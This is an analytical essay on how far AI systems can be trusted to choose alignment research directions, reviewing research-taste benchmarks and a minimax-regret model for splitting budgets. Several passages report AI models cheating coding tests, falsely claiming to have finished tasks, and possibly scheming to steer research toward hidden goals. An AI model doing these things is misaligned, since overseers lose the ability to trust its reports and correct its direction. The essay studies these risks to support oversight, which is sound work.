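# Sharing control of research direction with AI systems whose judgement cannot be checked

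## Research taste and why it is hard to check

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, approaches and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. No laboratory has the staff, computing power and time to try everything, so somebody has to exercise that judgement, and until recently it was always a person. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading AI companies and run a growing number of the experiments. Increasingly they also propose what to study next. How much of that choice people should hand over is an open problem, and it is hardest in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and to find out whether they do. Nobody can yet tell reliably whether an AI system's choice of direction in that field is a good one. (A research direction, or agenda, is a line of questions that receives staff,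 compute and time; a single experiment is one step within it.)

*Research Taste*, a one-line entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines taste as the intuition that leads researchers to productive questions. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a test of six AI models, defines it as judgement about experiments whose outcomes are still unknown. Together, these definitions explain most of why taste is hard to check. An intuition comes with no derivation that a second person could go through line by line, so the natural way to check it is to wait and see how the choices turn out. That works where outcomes arrive quickly and are easy to interpret, but in much of alignment research they are slow and hard to interpret.

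### Problem, approach, experiment

AI systems are much further along at some levels of taste than at others. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses an engineer's career to distinguish the levels. A new hire fixes a button that someone else reported as broken. A more experienced engineer is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. In research, the corresponding choices are how to design an experiment, how to approach a problem, and which problem to work on.

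One alignment problem, for example, is weak-to-strong supervision, or whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are, and researchers can simulate that situation with a pair of present-day models. A team that chooses this problem gives it staff and compute that could have gone to other work, such as studying models' internal workings. The team then has to choose an approach. It might discard the labels the weak supervisor is least confident about, let several weak supervisors vote, or change how the strong model learns from labels that are probably unreliable. Finally, someone has to design an experiment, which means choosing a pair of models, a task, and a comparison that would expose a spurious gain.

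In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-based agents handled the approach and the experiments by themselves. Humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The rule has a floor, which is the weak supervisor's own score, and a ceiling, which is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. What counts is how much of the gap a method recovers:

share recovered = (strong model's score under weak supervision − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

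If the floor were 60, the ceiling 80 and the score 75, the share of the gap closed would be 15/20, or 75 percent. Anthropic reports that two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

The result is strong evidence of taste in approaches and experiments for this one problem. It provides no evidence about whether the problem deserved the money, or whether a high share recovered between two test models predicts much about how well people could supervise a system far more capable than they are. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a good score on the original setup could not have ruled that out.

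### What makes a choice checkable

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

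A lack of clear criteria for success does little harm on its own. Hardly anyone could write down what makes something a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses easily. Tasks are hard to supervise when they lack clear criteria and human judgement on them is also systematically flawed. A laboratory could reduce random errors by averaging the answers of more reviewers, but if the reviewers share a bias, averaging adds confidence without correcting it.

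Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the hard-to-supervise tasks, though only in a footnote. It involves judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the collection is broad enough. Their longer discussion covers deciding what an indirect measurement implies about a system's alignment, and combining many uncertain pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. A funder of research directions needs both of these skills too, because nobody can judge whether an agenda is worth paying for without some view of what its results would show.

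Research taste is harder to check than the speed of code, which can be timed. At each model release, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Running the code immediately reveals whether an idea for speeding it up was bad, so the next idea can be better.

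Anthropic uses this kind of result to answer the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters, and that AI has not mastered it. The company argues that paradigm-shifting ideas are years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. This is a fair answer for research on capabilities, but it depends entirely on being able to see what breaks and to tolerate the failures.

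Alignment researchers want to know whether a system, once in use, will take actions its developers did not intend. They cannot safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch, so they study proxies, such as tests of honesty, models deliberately built with a known flaw, and probes of a model's internal representations. They must then judge what each result implies for the system people care about, and that judgement is fuzzy even when the experiment gave a clear result.

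Human judgement of this kind has a poor record. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because iteration corrects errors of judgement where hypotheses are easy to test. In psychology, where they are harder to test, correction has worked less well. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment could fare worse than either field, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system, and the mistake might be discovered only through the resulting catastrophe.

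Researchers can get some feedback without waiting for a catastrophe. Misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since their written reasoning frequently reveals their intentions or they do something obviously deceptive, and researchers can test techniques on them at low risk. But researchers must again rely on taste to judge whether a technique that works on these models will work on one that exceeds human ability, and testing this directly would be dangerous.

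### Why errors in AI research are harder to spot

All of this applies to human researchers too, whose taste once led them to support the aether theory. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-generated alignment research will probably be harder to find than human errors, even when no system is trying to deceive anyone.

Their most convincing reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval. When a task is hard to supervise, approval is not a reliable sign of correctness, so training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest, and further training may make them even harder to see.

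AI systems may also make mistakes that do not look like human ones. An agent might write a test for hidden misbehaviour and save it as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it. This reason seems weaker than optimisation pressure, because a mistake that no person would make can also be easy to spot. The file name is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtler cues, which are harder to control.

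Agents also produce research faster than people can read it, so there are more errors in total and reviewers are more rushed. Later, solutions for very capable systems might rest on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow at all, in which case human review would no longer work as a check. Different agents may also make the same errors because they share weights and training data.

They point out that people currently invent most of the measures of success, such as the share recovered in the weak-to-strong project, and agents optimise against them. Once agents invent the measures, they will also set much of the research agenda, and a flaw in one measure will carry over into every later study that optimises against it.

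Some parts of this argument have support. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for models of spring 2026, since superseded. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29 percent of samples. They grant that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The claim that AI-generated alignment research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research rests on reasoning about how developers train models, not on a count of errors in the two kinds of work. That reasoning is, if anything, stronger for choices of direction than for finished results, because reviewers can inspect a finished study's data and code but can judge a proposal only by its plausibility, which training on approval improves.

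### Three ways the judgement can fail

An AI system can choose a poor research direction simply by mistake. It may overrate an approach or miss a fatal objection, and these mistakes follow no particular pattern. People constantly make mistakes like these, and research managers guard against them with second opinions, small pilot studies and several projects run in parallel. The same methods should help with AI systems.

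A systematic bias towards what reviewers approve of is harder to deal with. Suppose the reviewers at a laboratory like agendas that promise clean charts within a month. A system trained on their approval will tend to propose such agendas and leave out slow theoretical ones. Each proposal may be defensible on its own, so the bias is visible only in the whole set and what is missing from it. The reviewers will find this hard to notice because the proposals match their own preferences.

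The remaining possibility is deliberate steering, in which a system chooses research directions that serve a hidden objective of its own. Bowkis and colleagues call the covert, strategic pursuit of such an objective scheming, and they set aside research sabotage by scheming systems to show that serious problems remain without it. Deliberate steering differs from the other failures because a system pursuing a particular outcome can adapt to the scrutiny it expects, so a good record is weaker evidence that its future choices will be good.

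### Between human control and full delegation

In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far a laboratory has automated it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1 it is an occasional convenience, and at 2 it assists while a person leads the work. At 3 it collaborates, doing large parts of the work under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI divided the tasks that call for taste more finely than others because people disagree about them.

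On the scale for choosing research directions, 0 is full human control and 5 is full delegation, in which the AI system decides which directions receive funding, with no human selection and no share reserved for humans. Delegation is partial when the AI decides some of the research direction and humans decide the rest. A laboratory could delegate partially by operating at an intermediate score or by running half its budget at 5 and half at 0.

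Humans still appear to make most decisions about research direction at frontier laboratories, which build the most advanced models. Kanke reports that in 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, assessed the use of agents inside four of these laboratories and found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The finding covers only four companies and is not proof, but it fits Anthropic's statement in June that large gaps persist when Claude has to choose goals and that research taste remains an area of human advantage "for now".

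A more recent figure is compatible with this, because it measures how much of the work AI carries out and leaves open who decided what to do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is the source of the figure in the title of Campbell's (2026) news report, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" here has roughly the meaning of Epoch AI's level 4, where the high-level request still comes from a person. A Chinese report by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, adds that the share was under 1 percent in February and that none of the measured work had become fully autonomous by August.

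杨 reports from the same figures that, in a single week of July, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the portion that went to AI-driven research. Taken at face value, this means that safety research, the field where direction is hardest to check, was about twice as AI-driven, measured by compute, as the company's research overall.

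The newest outside study does little to resolve the question of taste. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work by a small team, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and success at those is a poor guide to judgement where answers are unclear.

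People may also decide less than their formal control of the agenda suggests. Anthropic describes a surge of new ideas and initiatives from employees working with highly capable models, far more than the company can pursue. If AI helps write the list of ideas, it shapes the agenda even when a person makes every choice. In the later stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents propose new paradigms, new measures and the directions within them, while humans evaluate the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does with research grants.

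That arrangement is close to a proposal menu, in which AI systems write a set of proposals and humans choose among them. It protects against bad directions that a competent reviewer can recognise. It also takes reviewers' time, and any good proposals they wrongly turn down are lost. It protects much less against AI systems favouring proposals that people are likely to approve, because the people choosing may share the preferences that shaped the menu.

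A human reserve is a share of a laboratory's research money and compute set aside for directions that humans choose, though AI agents may run every experiment. Even if the AI system chooses the other directions badly, some research still follows human judgement. If the system's taste is better than the humans', the reserved research will progress more slowly than if the system had directed it.

A research programme can also divide control of its direction among several AI systems, each of which proposes or controls part of the agenda, so that one model's blind spot does not shape the whole agenda. This protects the programme only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. It combines easily with the other strategies, since several systems can contribute to one menu and the programme can keep a human reserve alongside them.

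## What tests of AI research taste have found

Scoring a model's research taste requires a standard for the right choice. Testers have used experienced researchers' preferences, what researchers in the field later published, and the results of running the experiments. Running the experiments is the most direct method, but it requires quick, clear results, which alignment research often lacks.

Most of the tests date from the second half of 2026. The best model barely beats guessing on one test and beats human experts on another. Differences in what the model had to choose and who marked the answer explain most of this apparent conflict.

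### Agreement with experts

Only one of the tests, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), is specifically about safety research. It measures how often a model prefers the same research proposal as an experienced safety researcher does. The work started from 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were.

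Nobody knows which of these proposals is better, so the researchers' preferences can only be checked against those of other researchers. Agreement was initially only slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance. When Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of others who had scored the same pair, they found 53 percent agreement.

The team then raised agreement by combining discussion with a filter for confidence. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Some disagreements turned out to come from one person having misread the proposal. The team measured agreement only across pairs, so partners could not raise it merely by persuading each other. The team kept only the preferences that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence, and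 agreement on those was 68 percent.

Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 53 percent before it and 49 percent after. When people were strongly confident without discussion, agreement was 59 percent. Discussion does seem to have made confidence more informative, since people who were still sure after hearing an objection agreed more often with the other pair. This reading is tentative because it rests on only 65 comparisons.

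The final benchmark keeps a pair only if the confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and it caps how often any one proposal can appear. For the 92 pairs that remain, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77 percent of the time. The estimate is indirect because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team had to compare scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

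The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5's score dropped to 48 percent when it had little time to think. The comparison does not include the two successors to Fable 5 released since.

Part of the shortfall is plain error. When the team swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, even though order has no bearing on a proposal's quality. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69 percent accuracy.

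The rest of the shortfall is harder to interpret, because a model loses a point whenever it disagrees with the researchers, even when it is right. Suppose the researchers all prefer projects with quick results, and this leads them all to choose the worse proposal in 30 of 100 pairs and the better one in the other 70. They would agree with one another on every pair, while a model that always picked the better proposal would score 70 and look like the weaker judge.

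The researchers' errors would do less damage if they were independent. In that case, 77 percent agreement would imply that each researcher was right about 87 percent of the time, and a perfect judge would also score about 87 percent, well above the humans. The agreement figures cannot show whether the errors are closer to independent or shared. But shared, systematic bias is what makes a task hard to supervise, so assuming independence here would be rash.

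Baig and colleagues chose to score against human preference because the hardest-to-verify tasks have no other standard. They point out that a model that predicts expert judgement well could stand in for researchers' feedback. That is a reasonable goal, but it is of limited help to a laboratory that wants to know whether a model's judgement is better than its researchers'.

Readers of *TASTE* on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often discuss new work, also objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements before the final scoring, while the models had not. A member of the team accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, but argued that a good reasoning model should make better use of its thinking time than of a scripted debate. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes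 on each proposal, which is short for a decision that could commit a team for months. That estimate matches the schedule, which allowed 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every fifteen proposals.

### Agreement with later publications

The work researchers choose to do is another guide to what they value, and they spend more than ten minutes on that choice. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, used citations as the right answer, but its developers came to suspect that citations were a flawed proxy. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used the later output of whole fields instead. They had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, then compared these with the papers that people published between January and August 2026.

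A language model summarises every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, another model checks the five most similar proposals for a match under each heading. Rare matches count for more. If a fraction p of human papers find a match under some heading among other human papers, that heading has the weight

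weight = −log₂ p

so a heading on which half the papers match has a weight of 1, and one on which a sixteenth of them match has a weight of 4.

Zhong and colleagues set the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. It is only about 10.5 to 14 percent, depending on the area, because two research groups rarely do quite the same thing. The agents reached 18 percent of the human level on ideas and 26 percent on the literature they cited. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals hardly helped, and scores levelled off well below those of the human papers.

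Disagreement with a field might mean that the agents had found something the field missed. To test this, eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were AI proposals and half were 2026 papers; within each half, some had a counterpart on the other side and some had none. If the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, reviewers should have liked them at least as much as the matched ones. They did not. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the expected success of matched proposals 15 points below that of the corresponding papers, and for unmatched documents the gap was 26 points. (The gap in overall rating was 11 points in both cases, so the difference lies in whether the reviewers thought the idea would work.)

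This is decent evidence that most of the unmatched ideas were weak, but the blinding was imperfect. Reviewers labelled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-written, against 39 percent of the papers. The comparison also favours the papers, because researchers mostly write up ideas that worked. Expected success is still a matter of opinion, and in other studies such opinions changed once people carried out the ideas. Finally, an average is little guide to the quality of the best few proposals, which are the ones a laboratory would want to find.

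The matching score looks like a poor measure of quality. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, an older Meta model, matched the most human ideas but had by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5, while the others got between 36 and 47. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching but had the highest ratings. None of the six was among the strongest models available by late 2026, so the 18 percent figure may also understate what the leading systems would do.

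### Results on fixed problems

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran the experiments instead of relying on opinion. To separate judgement from programming skill, they split the work between two agents. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code without knowing whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

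There are eight problems, all from AI development, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each comes with a numerical score and a budget of 40 hours on a single H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem and no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each problem is the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compare how much computing time the two sides needed:

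compute multiplier = (expert's time to reach a score) / (model's time to reach the same score)

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there are few problems and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. Still, its lower end is above 1, and the comparison is with the best of several experts. A run cost about $282, compared with about $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier for the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

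The models did not win through original ideas. An AI reviewer with access to the literature checked 540 of their official submissions and found precedents for every component. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so the lack of originality reflects the problems as much as the models. The experts were better at telling whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This would be a problem in alignment research, where there may be no hidden test data to reveal that a gain was only noise.

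One objection to these tests is that they reduce taste to optimising a metric. Someone else has chosen the problem, decided what counts as progress and built a fast way to measure it, and those decisions are a large part of what people mean by research taste. Kanke notes that in such tests the agent receives its problem instead of choosing it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, make the point more mildly, calling AI development a "much cleaner field" than the social science they study.

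Jaffe and Sherburn include picking interesting problems in their definition of taste, and they list its absence from their test as a limitation. They also say that they deliberately made the problems easy to verify, with scoring usually taking less than ten minutes. The test measures how efficiently a model reaches a given score, which is different from the value of the research.

They did test how much the results depend on seeing the metric, by hiding the scoring function and the data behind it on four of the problems. The Researcher knew a score existed but had to guess how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts had not faced the same handicap, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model compares with them. Opus 5.0 built its own test sets, often from public data that resembled its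 guess about the hidden data. So the objection is weaker against the claim that models design experiments well than against any claim that they know which problems to work on. Even in the harder version, though, there was a correct score for the model to guess at.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, used no score. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars to answer them, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The reviewers rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and then never fundamentally changed course. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

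Two papers are very little evidence. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. Even so, tests on fixed problems could easily miss these failures, because the score shows a model within hours that it should not have abandoned an idea.

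### Ranking their own experiments

A model that designs good experiments may still be bad at deciding which of them to run. Kanke's test addresses this most directly. Each agent read a recent paper on language processing, proposed five small experiments inspired by it, estimated how likely each was to pass a threshold the agent had set, and ranked the five by how much they deserved pursuing. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, whereas in ordinary research nobody finds out what the rejected experiments would have shown.

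The experiments were often good, but the agents' rankings of them were much less impressive. Three AI auditors and two AI novelty judges between them rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. An agent's first choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. That was only 3 percentage points better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15.

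A likely reason is that the agents barely re-ranked their experiments. In 47 percent of cases, their first choice was the experiment they had written first. The first-written experiments tended to be obvious. Models given only the paper had listed 61 percent of them as follow-ups, compared with 35 percent of those written fifth. First choices passed their thresholds 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for last choices. An agent that favours experiments likely to come out as planned will look productive but may learn less than it could.

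Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the threshold was passed, 0 if not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 obtained by using the rate at which experiments on the other papers had passed. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five short descriptions, forecast about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

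The test had no human comparison, and every judgement of value came from a model. Two of the three auditors were also models under test. Like the agents, the auditors tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so they may have overrated the agents' choices. However, the agents knew that every experiment would run regardless of their rankings. They might have ranked more carefully if the rankings had decided which experiments were funded.

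### Predicting which of two ideas will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested a narrower skill, predicting which of two methods for the same goal will do better on standard benchmarks. They took pairs of methods from conference papers that reported the comparison. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it look up older papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. It was right 77 percent of the time. Models without the special training did little or no better than guessing, even when they could look up the same papers.

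The human comparison used a harder set of 45 pairs on language processing. Twenty-five researchers took part, five on each of five topics they knew well. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), about what chance would give, while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). When Wen and colleagues picked out the best performer on each topic after the fact, those five researchers were right on 27 pairs (60 percent), two fewer than the system.

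The researchers here spent about nine minutes on a pair and did no better than chance at predicting what would work, which should lower confidence in treating expert preference as the right answer. The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' test spent a similarly short time on their proposals, and no experiment showed whether they were right. Experts may be better at judging whether a question matters than at predicting a benchmark winner, but neither study shows this.

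Wen and colleagues also tried 33 pairs in which one idea was new and unpublished. The system got 21 right, which is encouraging but could be luck. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) later showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that the skill does not require a large model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on results from public leaderboards, and it picked the better idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

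The skill transferred only partly to benchmarks outside language processing, where the better trained models scored between 46 and 49 percent, about the same as GPT-5 without special training. Some of their explanations were also poor. One version learned to justify its choice by calling an idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

Both studies suggest that a model can learn this part of taste from a large record of past outcomes. Alignment researchers have records like this for some narrow methods, such as defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), but nothing comparable for whole research agendas.

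### Which level of taste the tests measured

Hall and Myers directly tested how well AI models choose research questions, though in political science. They had 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, propose studies of American politics, each pairing an important causal question with a way to answer it. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a published paper by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser. The graders, some of them AI models and others doctoral candidates in the field, did not know which one a model had written. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would be more informative to answer.

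GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. From January 2026, almost all new models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better than Snyder on design, but graders still often found the models' questions substantially less valuable. The design comparison is a little unfair to Snyder, since many of the papers are decades old and the models could draw on everything published since.

The bigger problem with the result on questions is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. The models may lack a sense of what matters in politics, or, as Hall and Myers suggest, the quality of a question in such a field may be too unclear a standard for anyone to meet. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Baig and colleagues had much the same difficulty with safety proposals, and overcame it only by discarding most of the pairs on which researchers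 were unsure.

Zhong and colleagues' agents matched human papers on problems far more often than on approaches. This appears to be the reverse result, but two documents can share a problem that was not worth choosing, and an approach that no human paper shares may still be good. Human papers also match one another more often on problems, because a problem is usually less specific than an approach.

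| Test | What the model had to do | Right answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Choose between two safety proposals | Confident experts' preferences after discussion | Best model 60%; humans about 77% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Write proposals from the literature up to 2025 | Papers published in 2026 | 18% of the human level on ideas |
| Hall and Myers | Propose a question and a study design | Blind comparison with an expert's papers | 2026 models mostly better on design, worse on questions |
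| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments on a given problem | Score on hidden test data | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open-ended research question | Review by researchers who had studied it | Both papers rejected |
| Kanke | Propose and rank five experiments | AI auditors' ratings after all had run | First choice was the favourite in 38% of cases; 20% by chance |
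| Wen and colleagues | Predict which of two ideas wins | Published benchmark results | 64.4%; expert majority 48.9% |
| Mule and colleagues | Predict which of two ideas wins | Leaderboard results | 77.1% after training; 25% by guessing |

Researchers have measured taste in choosing experiments and approaches against real outcomes, and the best models now do at least as well as human experts when the problem is fixed and feedback is quick. Nobody has measured taste in choosing problems that way. The relevant tests rely on opinion or on resemblance to what people published. In Kanke's test, agents could pick their own question, but their experiments mostly stayed close to the paper they started from, and only 5 percent opened a new direction. A laboratory would be delegating the choice between research agendas, and no test compares two agendas by what each produced after a year of funding.

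In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers behind *TASTE* said it was uncertain how well taste learned on easily verified research would generalise to research that is hard to verify. The one direct comparison available is not encouraging. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best human experts on the four problems where Jaffe and Sherburn later hid the metric, but scored close to chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers prefer. Some of that gap may reflect the researchers' mistakes, but a laboratory could not infer from the first result that the model would choose a safety agenda well. Similarly, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who built Anthropic's successful weak-to-strong agents, would hand over well-specified problems so that people have more time for vaguer and riskier bets.

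## When splitting the budget beats choosing one side

A laboratory that cannot tell how well an AI system would choose safety agendas still has to decide how much of its budget the system should direct. Under the simplest assumptions, splitting the budget between human and AI choices never does better on average than giving everything to one side, even though a split looks more cautious.

Suppose that human-chosen research yields 1 unit of value per unit of budget and AI-chosen research yields a. This number a is the AI system's taste multiplier, and the laboratory does not know it. If the laboratory has a budget of 1 and delegates a share d, the total value is

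value = d·a + (1 − d) = 1 + d(a − 1)

Each further unit of budget given to the AI system changes the total by a − 1, however much the system already controls. A laboratory that wants the highest expected value can replace a with its average estimate of a. Delegating everything (d = 1) is then best if that average is above 1, and delegating nothing is best if it is below 1. If the average is exactly 1, every share gives the same expected total, so splitting the budget has no advantage in that case either.

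If an AI system's multiplier is either 2.3 or 0, a 44 percent chance of 2.3 gives an average of 1.01, and the whole budget goes to the system. At 43 percent the average is 0.99 and the system gets nothing. (The 2.3 is the best model's multiplier in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design. It is only an illustration here, because nobody has measured a multiplier for agendas.) So close to the dividing line, the two choices are worth almost the same on average, which makes the abrupt switch less reckless than it looks. But uncertainty about the multiplier is not by itself a reason to split the budget, and a case for splitting has to add an assumption that this model leaves out.

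### Limiting the largest regret

A wish to avoid very large mistakes may be another reason to split the budget. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, the economist Charles Manski (2009) illustrates this with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. Giving each treatment to half the population removes the risk that everyone dies, but guarantees that half do. Manski thinks a reasonable agency could choose either approach.

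For less stark choices, Manski uses minimax regret, a criterion that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of a decision is how much less value it yields than the best decision one could have made knowing the facts. Under minimax regret, the decision maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The criterion suits what economists call ambiguity, where a decision maker can list the possibilities but cannot credibly assign probabilities to them.

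To apply it, the laboratory needs a lower bound L and an upper bound U for a. If L is above 1 or U is below 1, there is no dilemma, so suppose that L is below 1 and U above it. If the AI system's directions turn out better, the laboratory will regret the share it kept, and the loss is at most (1 − d)(U − 1). If they turn out worse, it will regret the share it delegated, and the loss is at most d(1 − L). Delegating more shrinks the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

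(1 − d)(U − 1) = d(1 − L)

d = (U − 1)/(U − L)

Manski's formula is the same, except that the known value of existing policy replaces the 1. Setting U at 2.3 gives the following shares.

| Lower bound L | Share delegated | Largest regret with this split | Largest regret, full delegation | Largest regret, no delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 57% | 0.57 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
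| −1 | 39% | 0.79 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

A lower bound of 0 means that the AI-chosen research might be worthless. At −1, each unit spent on it might cancel a unit of good work elsewhere, for instance by leading other teams to build on a flawed safety result. In every row, the split has a smaller worst-case regret than either extreme. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows more generally that whenever it is unclear which of two options is better, the minimax-regret choice is a mixture, and ruling out mixtures increases the maximum regret.

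Savage preferred this criterion to maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. In the budget model, the worst case is 1 for human-chosen work and a lower value, L, for AI-chosen work, so a laboratory following maximin would delegate nothing even if U were 100. Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that it can leave people acting as if they were completely ignorant, no matter how much relevant evidence they collect.

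Minimax regret does not always lead to a split in practice. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) makes an exception for large fixed costs, which are common in research. An agenda that needs four specialists and its own training runs may produce nothing on 5 percent of a budget.

The model also treats the value of human-chosen work as known, which is generous to the humans. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a formula for two uncertain options:

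share to AI = (U_AI − L_human) / [(U_AI − L_human) + (U_human − L_AI)]

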